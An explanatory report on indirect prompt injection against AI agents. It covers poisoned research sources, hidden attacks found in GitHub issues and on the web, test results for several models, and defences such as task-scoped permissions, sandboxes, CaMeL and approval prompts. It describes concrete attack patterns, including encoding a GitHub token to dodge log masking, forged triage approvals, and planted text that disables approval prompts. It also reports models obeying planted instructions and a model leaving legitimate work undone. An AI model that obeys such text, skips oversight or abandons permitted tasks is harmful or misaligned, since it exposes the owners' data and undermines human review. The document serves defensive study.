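Zhu and colleagues also varied the documents' appearance. Documents that looked like academic papers misled the agent 61% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts. This suggests that a Reddit comment is among the less convincing options, though it is much easier to plant than a fake paper. The documents' rank in the search results made almost no difference.

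The researchers couldn't alter Gemini Deep Research's web searches, so they supplied the false documents as local files and left its online search on. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and in 54% when given three. It may have given these files more weight than it would give a page from the open web.

### Reminders, filters and blocked sites

Dong and colleagues found that the simplest defence, warning the agent that some websites are unreliable, hardly helped. A filter worked better. They had GPT-4.1-mini check each search result before the agent received it, which cut the attack's success rate roughly in half, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the false pages. The researchers hadn't tried to make those pages hard to detect, so a careful attacker would probably get more through.

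GPT-4.1-mini recognized many false pages when checking them was its only task, but accepted nearly all of them when answering a question. Similarly, every document in Zhu and colleagues' test had failed a check by five models, including the three that ran the agents, but the agents still adopted the false conclusions. The coding agents that identified a malicious package only in a later review had the same problem.

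Some filters look for unnatural wording, which is common in text that an attacker has optimized by computer. Zhang and colleagues tried three such filters and found that their planted comments were more fluent than genuine ones. A filter that removed the least natural text would therefore have kept the planted comments and deleted genuine ones.

Blocking all user-written platforms stops the Cornell attack. Zhang and colleagues object that it makes reports worse, but they measured only a tiny drop in Co-STORM's average quality score, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score mainly reflects how well the model writes and would miss the loss of first-hand accounts. That is plausible for a question about a neighbourhood restaurant, but they don't demonstrate it with their own numbers. Blocking also doesn't protect against false pages on an attacker's own website.

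### Whether checking other sources helps

Checking more sources usually helps if the agent does it. GPT-4.1-mini with tool calling failed in about 74% of Dong and colleagues' cases whether they allowed it three searches or nine, because it often stopped early. When they forced it to use all its searches, the failure rate fell to 50% with three and 37% with nine. However, the false page appeared only in the first search and all later results were genuine, whereas a real attacker's page could come up again.

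Several false pages can also make checking counterproductive because they appear to confirm one another, though in two studies a single false page had most of the effect. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) gave models ten search results at a time and varied how many were fabricated. The models accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time with one fabricated document and at least 98% of the time with five or more. Zhu and colleagues found little increase after the first document in the open-source agents, whose average rate was 54.7% with one and 58.3% with five.

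One reason may be that genuine sources often don't contradict a made-up claim. Restaurant guides don't mention that a made-up restaurant doesn't exist, so an agent that looks only for disagreement will find none. To catch the claim, it would have to treat the lack of any independent mention as a reason for doubt.

Zhu and colleagues tried something close to this by telling DeerFlow to treat information as unverified until a primary or independent source supported it. The adoption rate fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. With one model, using both methods worked slightly worse than using either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them as confirmation.

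A person can check where a claim comes from more easily than whether it is true. In the Cornell tests, Co-STORM almost always cited the altered page when it received one. If the shop's owner opened the link before ordering, they would see that the recommendation came from a single recent comment in the thread.

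## How often planted instructions occur on GitHub and the web, and how often they work

Nearly all the attacks in the earlier sections were researchers' demonstrations, which can't show how often strangers plant instructions for other people's agents. In a study published in November 2026, Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that agents receive but people don't see. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. When they tried these attacks on five current models, one small model carried out eight of them and the other four carried out none.

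Both researchers work for Radware, the security company that reported ShadowLeak. Their finding that attacks are rare is more believable because it doesn't help Radware sell protection.

### Searching for hidden text instead of keywords

Two thirds of the items came from a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests that people and agents created on GitHub between June and September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which let the researchers include comments and go back to August 2025. The archive is now very incomplete. In August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues in the researchers' own collection, so they probably missed many earlier attacks. They also searched the READMEs of the two million projects with the most stars.

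Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of planted instructions, such as demands to ignore previous instructions. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, like "return exactly". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of filters. The search would also have missed any attack that used different words or another language.

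They looked for hidden text instead. They collected HTML comments, which GitHub's pages don't display, from issues, pull requests and comments. In READMEs, they also looked for invisible characters, text in the background colour and styling that hides text on other sites. About 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments, or 3.4%, contained hidden text, most of which had nothing to do with agents.

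A fast model flagged 34,448 of these items as possible injections, and a stronger model kept 13,141. The researchers then compared the hidden text with the projects' templates for new issues and pull requests. Templates often contain hidden guidance, which GitHub copies into every item created from them. In 7,890 of the 13,141 items, all the hidden text came from a template, so the person who filed the item hadn't written it.

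Nakibly and Babo checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand and accepted 2,281 as text meant for agents. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 of them were. The check found another 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a milder category, for a total of 43.

The manual check couldn't recover attacks that the models had already discarded. The fast model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which later carried out eight of the attacks. The researchers had told Luna to treat the hidden text only as data, but any attack that still got Luna to clear it is missing from the count.

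### What the hidden text was for

Of the 2,281 items, 1,519 (two thirds) were notes from projects to their own agents. In one project, for example, an agent that takes on a task leaves a hidden claim in the discussion so that other agents will skip it. Another 374 items influenced what an agent wrote, often by asking an AI reviewer to comment in a particular language, and 345 restricted agents, for instance by telling them not to fill in a section reserved for a person. The remaining 43 (2%) were attacks.

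Hidden text for agents rose from 7.0 to 15.4 items per million over the four months of complete data. Nearly all of the increase came from projects' notes to their own agents. The data don't show an increase in attacks. There were 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and a single account posted 11 of the June attacks.

The notes could still make future attacks easier, because anyone who can comment can copy a project's format. Of the notes, 47, in ten projects, recorded an approval or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo found no attacker who had copied a real note, and they didn't examine whether the projects' software checks who wrote a note before acting on it.

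### The attackers' goals and targets

The researchers counted a text as an attack if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were attempts to steal secrets. In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. In a hidden comment, they instructed the project's own agent for finding duplicate issues to encode its GitHub token and store it where a later step might publish it. The encoding would have prevented GitHub from automatically masking the token in logs.

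Sixteen attacks tried to use an agent for a side job. Eleven of these were the June issues, which one account had posted in its own repositories as bait. Any agent that took on the work was supposed to star all of the account's projects first. In a more inventive case, the owner of a small Discord game used an agent to build features, and a user requested a new command. The request included hidden instructions to make the command award that user a million points and to keep this secret during review.

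The other eight attacks tried to forge an agent's decision. One issue in a Microsoft project included a fake note to the triage agent claiming that the issue had already passed review.

Many of the attackers chose their targets carefully. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Twenty-four addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and 17 of those were triage agents. In nine cases, the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields, which they could have learned only from the project's workflow files.

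Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services researchers often use to prove an attack has worked, and several of the targeted projects pay for reports of security flaws. Nakibly and Babo excluded declared tests that could do no harm, but they counted these attacks because the services can receive real secrets. The number of attacks by criminals may therefore be well below 43.

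On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. One had been edited and eight had been deleted, seven by the bait account and only one by a targeted project. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but agents can still read closed issues.

### Why most of the attacks were in issues

Thirty-nine of the attacks were in issues and four in pull requests. Nakibly and Babo say this is because any outsider can open an issue for a project's own agent to read, whereas an attack on visitors' agents through the README requires a maintainer to help or fail to notice.

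The researchers found attacks in only four READMEs, which came from two projects and a renamed copy of each. The lead developer of one project had added an encoded instruction to buy "BETA tokens". The other project's README contained an instruction for coding agents to download and run a whole model-training process without asking the user to confirm.

Per item, though, attacks were more common in READMEs. They appeared in four of two million, or one in 500,000, which is more than six times the rate for issues, pull requests and comments. But counting projects is fairer, because a project has one main README and may have thousands of issues. Attackers had used issues or pull requests in 32 repositories and READMEs in four. This supports the explanation that outsiders prefer issues, but it doesn't mean that an agent is safer reading a README than an issue.

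Nakibly and Babo also searched 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories and found no attacks. At the rate they found in popular READMEs, a sample of that size would contain only half an attack on average, so this result is very weak evidence for their view that attackers don't operate in obscure new projects.

The count also leaves out all visible attacks. The README steps that worked in up to 85% of Kao and colleagues' attempts were a visible part of the setup guide, so this search would not have found them. It would also have missed the issue that probably led to the Cline incident, because the instructions were in its title. The researchers didn't search instruction files such as AGENTS.md either, although Isbarov and colleagues' most reliable attacks on live workflows used these files. One in 3.3 million is the rate of known hidden attacks, and the rate of all attacks on GitHub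 is higher by an unknown amount.

### Trying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo tested each of the 43 attacks on five models. Each model played the kind of agent that the attacker had targeted, such as a triage agent or a code reviewer. Its tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments were fake, so the researchers could record the model's requests without carrying them out. They then repeated every test with the HTML comments removed, and counted an action as obedience only if the same model didn't also take it in this second run.

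The table gives the number of responses out of 43.

| Model | Carried out the attack | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with hidden text removed | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 6 | 0 |

Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five. It carried out half of the attacks meant to forge a decision, but only four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. Adding labels is part of a triage agent's normal work, so a planted request to add one may be harder to recognize as an attack. In one of those four thefts, Luna issued a request to contact the attacker's server and print the settings of the computer it was running on.

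Luna's 19% also depends on how the researchers counted the attacks. Luna followed the instructions in none of the 11 bait issues, which were nearly identical. Counting those as one attack raises its rate to 8 of 33, or 24%. Seven of the eight successful attacks were against triage agents, and a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model like Luna.

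Claude Opus 5.5 never followed the planted instructions, but it left the legitimate task undone on about half of the items by giving no answer. An outsider could exploit this to stop a triage agent from processing an issue. GPT-5.6 Terra answered every item without following the planted instructions, so a model can resist these attacks and still complete the task.

Each model responded to each attack only once. Zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, even if we treat the attacks as independent. The researchers judged multi-step attacks by the first response alone, so they may have missed models that would have obeyed later. But a real workflow might have blocked some of the commands that Luna requested. The models' instructions only approximated those in the real projects.

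None of the models carried out an attack once the researchers had removed the HTML comments, partly because the researchers had chosen only attacks that were in such comments.

### The open web

Hidden instructions are about as common on the web as on GitHub, but website owners wrote most of those on the web, usually to interfere with programs that copy their pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages. Adding results from two search services brought the total to 15,387.

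Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 per million items with roughly 13 per million for the web. The web figure comes from dividing all 15,387 instructions by the 1.2 billion addresses, but only 12,075 of them came from those addresses, so the correct rate is about 10 per million. The instructions were concentrated on 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the archive sample.

In that sample, the sites' operators wrote 81% of the instructions. Visitors added only 220, or 1.8%, in places such as forums and blog comments. Over half of the full set of 15,387 were meant to make the model produce garbage, and the most common wording was a request for random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to prevent reuse of a site's content or to detect automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to obtain private data or the owner's hidden instructions to the model.

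Khodayari and colleagues searched by keyword because more elaborate methods would have been too slow for so many pages. They checked the matches with automatic grouping and manual review. About 43% of the matches from Common Crawl were real planted instructions, a much higher share than on GitHub, where people write about prompt injection more often. But the keywords also influenced what they found. They report that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task directly, which is unsurprising because many of the search phrases were orders to ignore earlier instructions.

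They then tested 100 of the texts by having 13 models summarize each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did worst, at 8.0%, when given plain text, which lacks the markup that could show that a passage was hidden. Across all the models, the rates for the other formats were 0.2 to 1.1%, although some of those pages were too long for some models to process. These rates are poor evidence of how often an agent would leak data, because the models had no tools and most of the texts asked for meaningless output.

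Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and then checked the results by hand. They mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business, advice for AI summaries and attempts to keep agents away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete the user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. The researchers did not find many uses of the advanced data-theft techniques that others had published in 2025.

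Google also found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the underlying numbers, so this could mean a few dozen extra pages or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's report with one by the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took the reuse of wording on several sites as a sign of organized tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they found, but they caution that this reuse doesn't show coordination.

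### How attacks can be rare and still work

The number of successful attacks depends on how many people plant instructions, how many of those texts reach an agent with useful permissions, and how often the agent obeys. In a laboratory test, researchers plant the text and give it to a suitable agent themselves, so they measure only how often the agent obeys. The success rate can therefore be 85% even if very few attacks occur outside the laboratory. If agents had obeyed all 43 attacks on GitHub, one attack would have succeeded for every 3.3 million items.

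Laboratory attackers can also revise a text until it works, which most real attackers can't do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found successful attacks on every model. A test that uses already refined texts will give much higher rates than one that counts all the failures along the way.

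Whether people plant instructions depends on what they expect to gain. Google suggests that attackers have so far found the method difficult and the agents too unreliable, and it expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attacks become cheaper. The practice is already more common in job applications, where the benefit is obvious: an applicant has good reason to think that an AI will read the résumé, and may get an interview if the injection works. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden injections in about 1% of roughly 200,000 real résumés, hundreds of times the rates on GitHub and the web. More than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instruction, so a search for typical commands would have missed most of them.

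The GitHub average of one attack in 3.3 million items also hides large differences between projects, and it can understate the risk to those that run an agent with valuable permissions. Most of the 142.7 million items probably never reach such an agent, while attackers deliberately seek out projects that run one. The Gemini CLI project received four of the 43 attacks between March and August 2026. Its issue and pull request numbers rose by about 7,300 in that time, which suggests a rate of roughly one attack in 2,000.

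A company also can't apply that average to its support desk, because these searches don't cover customers' tickets, private mail or error logs, which only the companies that receive them can read. The furniture shop's owner could search her own old tickets for planted instructions, but nobody has published a count for support desks in general.

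## Measures that limit what an injected instruction can do

The furniture shop's owner doesn't know how many of her tickets contain planted instructions. She can make her agent less likely to follow one by choosing a model trained to resist them and by screening the tickets first. She can also restrict what the agent is able to do if it follows one anyway.

The newest models resist most planted instructions, but their developers still find some that work in their own tests. Restricting what an agent is allowed to do can stop many of these. In one test on a coding agent, giving each part only the permissions it needed cut successful attacks from 33 in 75 runs to 3. The agent completed as many repairs as before but took considerably longer.

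### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions. The models learn to resist these instructions while still completing the user's task. Completing the task matters because a model can also resist an attack by not doing the work, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on about half of the GitHub items that Nakibly and Babo tested.

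*SecPO* (2026) reports that adversarial training reduced attack success by about a factor of ten for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. A successful attack also took an average of 227 queries to the model instead of 109, and cost $34.90 instead of $5.92. However, $35 is still very little for someone who hopes to steal a customer database.

The attacks that still worked often presented the unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a README added an unrelated coding requirement to a repair job. The agent did the repair and also wrote a helper program that used MD5, an outdated and weak method of protecting data. In one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so the user had no failed task to make her suspicious.

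### Developers' figures by setting and number of attempts

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 96.23%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The security company Gray Swan also tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also gives the result of a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts. Older results show more clearly how the setting and the number of attempts matter. VentureBeat reports them for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* does so for its predecessor.

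| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use combined | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tool use and computer use combined | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
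| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extra safeguards | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test with very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test with very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test with very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, but most attackers eventually succeeded when it operated a screen. A single figure for a model can therefore be misleading, and OpenAI's 8.5% combines three settings that may differ just as much. The figures for Astra and Opus 5 may also reflect different selections of attacks or different safeguards, so they allow only a rough comparison of the two companies.

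Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released two newer models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

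Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's internal test was about 0.21% per attempt. An attacker who sent one attack to each of 1,000 companies could expect about two to succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 330 tickets to the furniture shop would have about an even chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.9979³³⁰ is about 0.5. That many strange tickets from one customer would attract attention, but an attacker could spread them over months and many email addresses.

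The results for Opus 4.5 depart from this assumption. At 4.7% per attempt, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, presumably because every attempt failed in some scenarios while an early one succeeded in others. The formula therefore overstates how much repeated attempts help the attacker on average, but the shop's owner doesn't know which kind of scenario her own agent resembles.

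### Filters and the claim of 85% success

A company can filter incoming text before it reaches the model or add other safeguards around the model. In a browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with an early set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set, so good safeguards can help even a fairly resistant model. Narrower filters, which strip hidden comments or check READMEs and search results, miss attacks that are visible, linked or plausibly worded.

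Maloyan and Namiot (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, they reviewed 78 studies in January 2026 and concluded that attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences when the attacker revises the attack to get past a particular defence.

Maloyan and Namiot took their success rates mainly from three sources rather than averaging 78 studies, and they didn't repeat the experiments. The most relevant numbers are in a table of six detection systems. The reported success rates of attacks on these systems were at most 12%, but adaptive attacks succeeded 78 to 93% of the time. The adaptive rates average about 86%, although only three of the six exceed 85%.

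Another "85%+" figure in the review is the share of attack types that worked on at least one platform, so an attack type that failed on every platform but one would still count.

The review is therefore good evidence that a determined attacker can get past a detector, especially one the attacker can practise on. It doesn't measure how often a model like Astra follows injected instructions, because none of the six systems in the table is a model trained to resist them. Astra's 8.5% comes from a fixed set of attacks that nobody had rewritten for Astra, so an attacker who adapted might succeed more often. Astra's internal result is also limited, because it comes from GPT-Red, the kind of attacker OpenAI used in training.

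### Permissions that planted text can't widen

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. This is difficult for a coding agent because its job changes with every request. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope to set permissions for each task before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written.

CapScope first makes a separate call to the model, giving it only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a list of permissions. The harness stores the list outside the model's context, so text the agent reads later can't add to it.

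Each permission is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of action (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a test of the details, such as whether a file is in a certain folder. The harness carries out a tool call only if the agent holds a permission for that type of action and the call's details pass its test. When the main agent gives part of the work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets its own permissions. Each must have a test *φ′* at least as strict as the original, so any action that passes *φ′* would also pass *φ*.

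Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix her login code, and a message planted in the test output tells the agent to replace a security key with one the attacker knows. The key is in an ordinary source file, so a list of forbidden files wouldn't protect it. The agent as a whole must also be able to edit source code to make the fix. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that runs the tests receives the message but can't write source code, so the harness refuses the change. Another sub-agent has permission to make the fix.

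Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three conventional arrangements.

| Arrangement | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Permissions for the task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
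| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the attacks used actions that would be normal in another task. Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the injected action in 34 runs, so the improvement came from the harness blocking actions, not from the model being more cautious.

The agent completed four fewer repairs with CapScope than with no restrictions. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction had left out a permission the repair needed. In two others, a sub-agent found the right change but couldn't make it, and the main agent didn't pass the work to one that could. In the last three, the repair passed its tests but the agent ran out of time. The added time was a bigger drawback than the lost repairs, partly because the model often repeated requests that the harness had refused. A developer watching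 the run could have stopped the model after the first refusal.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, the instruction file. CapScope can fail when a permission is wider than the subtask needs, or when planted text influences which permissions the main agent requests for a sub-agent. It also doesn't keep data secret, since an agent may be allowed to read one file and write its contents to another. The evaluation covered only small Python repairs and one model, Qwen3.5-Flash. A large restructuring of a project would probably need more permissions that nobody predicted.

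### Sandboxes and outbound connections

An agent with permission to run a project's tests can run any code those tests contain, so CapScope needs a sandbox around it. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes how Claude Code's sandbox limits the files a program can open and the network connections it can make. The surrounding system enforces both limits, whatever the model does. Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control.

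Limits on network access and file access are both necessary. A program with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read. If it can read the whole computer, one unguarded connection is enough to do serious damage.

Anthropic advises companies to let an agent connect only to the destinations it needs. However, access to a destination allows everything the agent can do there, including operations the company didn't intend. PromptArmor used this to get Claude Cowork to upload files to an attacker's account on a permitted site. A company can reduce the risk by routing requests through a program that adds the company's own credentials and rejects any others.

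A sandbox also doesn't check the work an agent produces inside it. The agent can write a security flaw into a program without opening a forbidden file or connection, and the flaw takes effect when the developer releases the program.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The second reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an order number, but can't call any tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks whether a tool may use it.

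With CaMeL, the furniture shop's plan might be to read the ticket, find the order it refers to, and send the customer the delivery date. The customer's extra sentence about someone else's address would reach only the second model, which couldn't add a step to the plan.

According to Maloyan and Namiot, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so this is about 75. CaMeL's restrictions can account for at most the remaining 23%, because agents without such restrictions also fail some tasks.

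CaMeL works best when the first model can write the plan without knowing what the text will contain. A support agent can often do this, but a coding agent may not know what to repair until it has read an error message. Bouras and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers evaluated it on web and email agents, not on coding work.

The second model can still return a false value, such as another customer's order number, so the interpreter must also check that the order belongs to the person who wrote the ticket. Research on "agent data injection", published in July 2026 and described by The Hacker News, shows that false data can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. One defence that tracked the origin of all data stopped these attacks, but agents using it finished only about a third of their ordinary tasks.

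Meta's Rule of Two is a simpler way to divide the work. It allows an agent only two of three risky properties in a session. The shop's agent has all three, because it reads strangers' tickets, opens customer records and sends replies. It has to read tickets, so the owner can remove either of the other two. The agent could lose access to customer records and still answer general questions about oil and delivery areas, but not questions about an order. Or it could keep that access and draft replies for an employee to check and send.

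The rule has no completion rate comparable to CapScope's, because how much the agent can still do depends on which property the designer gives up. When the rule is applied session by session, the shop's agent can read a ticket in one session and open customer records in the next, but the second session must not include the ticket's text or a summary that repeats its instructions.

### When to ask a person

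An approval prompt lets an agent keep a dangerous permission without using it unsupervised. Maloyan and Namiot suggest four levels for coding agents. The agent could read project files without notice, but its changes to them would appear in a log. It would need approval to run shell commands, connect to the network or open other projects. It couldn't read credentials or change the system at all.

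This is a sensible order of risk, but a developer may run hundreds of shell commands a day through her agent. Exame reports that Anthropic acknowledges constant approval requests make people pay less attention to what they approve. A sandbox can reduce these requests, because the agent needs permission only for actions outside the sandbox's boundaries.

The approval prompt must also give the user enough information to decide. The Hacker News reports that Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, asked for approval to click an element on a page without identifying the element or giving a reason. A useful prompt from the shop's agent would show the customer's name, the refund amount and the account that would receive it. The program that makes the payment should supply these details, since a misled model could describe them wrongly.

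The agent must not be able to turn off approval prompts. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let planted text turn them off, because Copilot could edit its own settings file, which included an option to approve every tool call automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring users to enable that option themselves.

OpenAI tested instructions that tell a model when to ask for approval, using simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases without these instructions and 8.0% with them. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%.

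These tests covered mistakes in general, so they don't show how well approval works against injected instructions. The model also decided when to ask for approval. A planted instruction that can make it issue a refund might also make it skip that request, so the harness should block every refund until a person approves it.

### The shop's ticketing agent before and after

Suppose the furniture shop has also given its agent tools for refunds and for editing customer records. The owner then reduces the agent's permissions as follows.

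| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading tickets | All tickets | Only the ticket that started the run |
| Reading customer records | All customers | Only the customer who wrote the ticket |
| Sending replies | Any address, with links and images | The address in that customer's record, as plain text |
| Paying refunds | Any amount | None until an employee approves it |
| Editing or deleting records | All records | None |

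The program that starts the agent looks up the ticket author's customer number and sets it on the database connection. The model can't change the number, so a request for another customer's address returns nothing. If someone forges a customer's email address to see her order, the reply goes to the real customer. The agent also has no tool that can delete or encrypt records.

Suppose the shop gets 100 tickets a week. Seventy are general questions or concern the writer's own order, and the agent can still answer them by itself. Twenty ask for refunds, which the agent prepares and an employee approves. The last ten come from an unknown address or concern someone else's order, such as a gift, so an employee has to handle them. If an approval takes one minute and a full reply takes six, the restrictions add 80 minutes of employee work a week.

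The agent also can no longer compare different customers' tickets, so it may not notice that one delivery van has delayed 15 orders. The owner could get much of this information from an ordinary database report on order dates, which doesn't use text written by customers. Finding a pattern that appears only in the complaints, such as a bench that splits in frost, would require another agent. That agent could read all the tickets and write a summary for the owner, but it wouldn't need to open customer records or send messages to anyone else.

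A planted instruction could still make the agent promise a refund that the shop hasn't approved, or give false advice about a product. An employee might also approve a fraudulent refund because the agent's explanation sounds reasonable. But these attacks affect one customer's case at a time, while the original permissions put every customer's record at risk.

### Coding agents

For a coding agent, the most useful measure is a sandbox that contains only the project and no valuable credentials. A dependency may run its own code during installation, so recognizing harmful READMEs and error messages isn't enough. The sandbox can allow downloads from a package registry and block other connections. The developer then can't test against live services unless she adds a test account with few rights.

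The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own settings or instruction files without approval. In an automated workflow, the job that reads strangers' issues shouldn't share a cache or credentials with the job that releases the software. Giving each sub-agent its own permissions, as in CapScope, makes sense for long tasks in which one sub-agent runs unfamiliar code and another makes changes. The extra time is harder to justify for a quick correction to one file.

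A person still has to review the finished code, including any new dependencies, because an attacker can get the agent to put something harmful in it. The reviewer should look at the raw changes before reading the agent's summary, which may leave out the harmful part, as it did in NVIDIA's demonstration.

### Research agents

A research agent that uses only public pages can run without access to private files, stored logins or tools that change anything, with little loss of usefulness. If the user also wants it to consult private files, it is safest to split the research into two stages.

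When the shop's owner wants a cheaper timber supplier, one agent can collect current prices from the web without access to her purchasing files. A second agent, with no network connection, can then compare those prices with her files. The second agent still reads the suppliers' text and may follow an instruction planted there, but it can't send her prices out by requesting a web page. Its report should appear as plain text, without images or links that could carry data out.

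With this arrangement, the second agent cannot look up anything new it finds in the private files. If the files mention an unfamiliar grade of timber, the owner has to decide whether to start another web search and what the query may reveal. For research that moves between private files and the web many times, these decisions could take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

None of these limits stops a false claim from reaching the report, so the owner still has to check important claims, such as whether the cheaper timber is suitable for outdoor benches.
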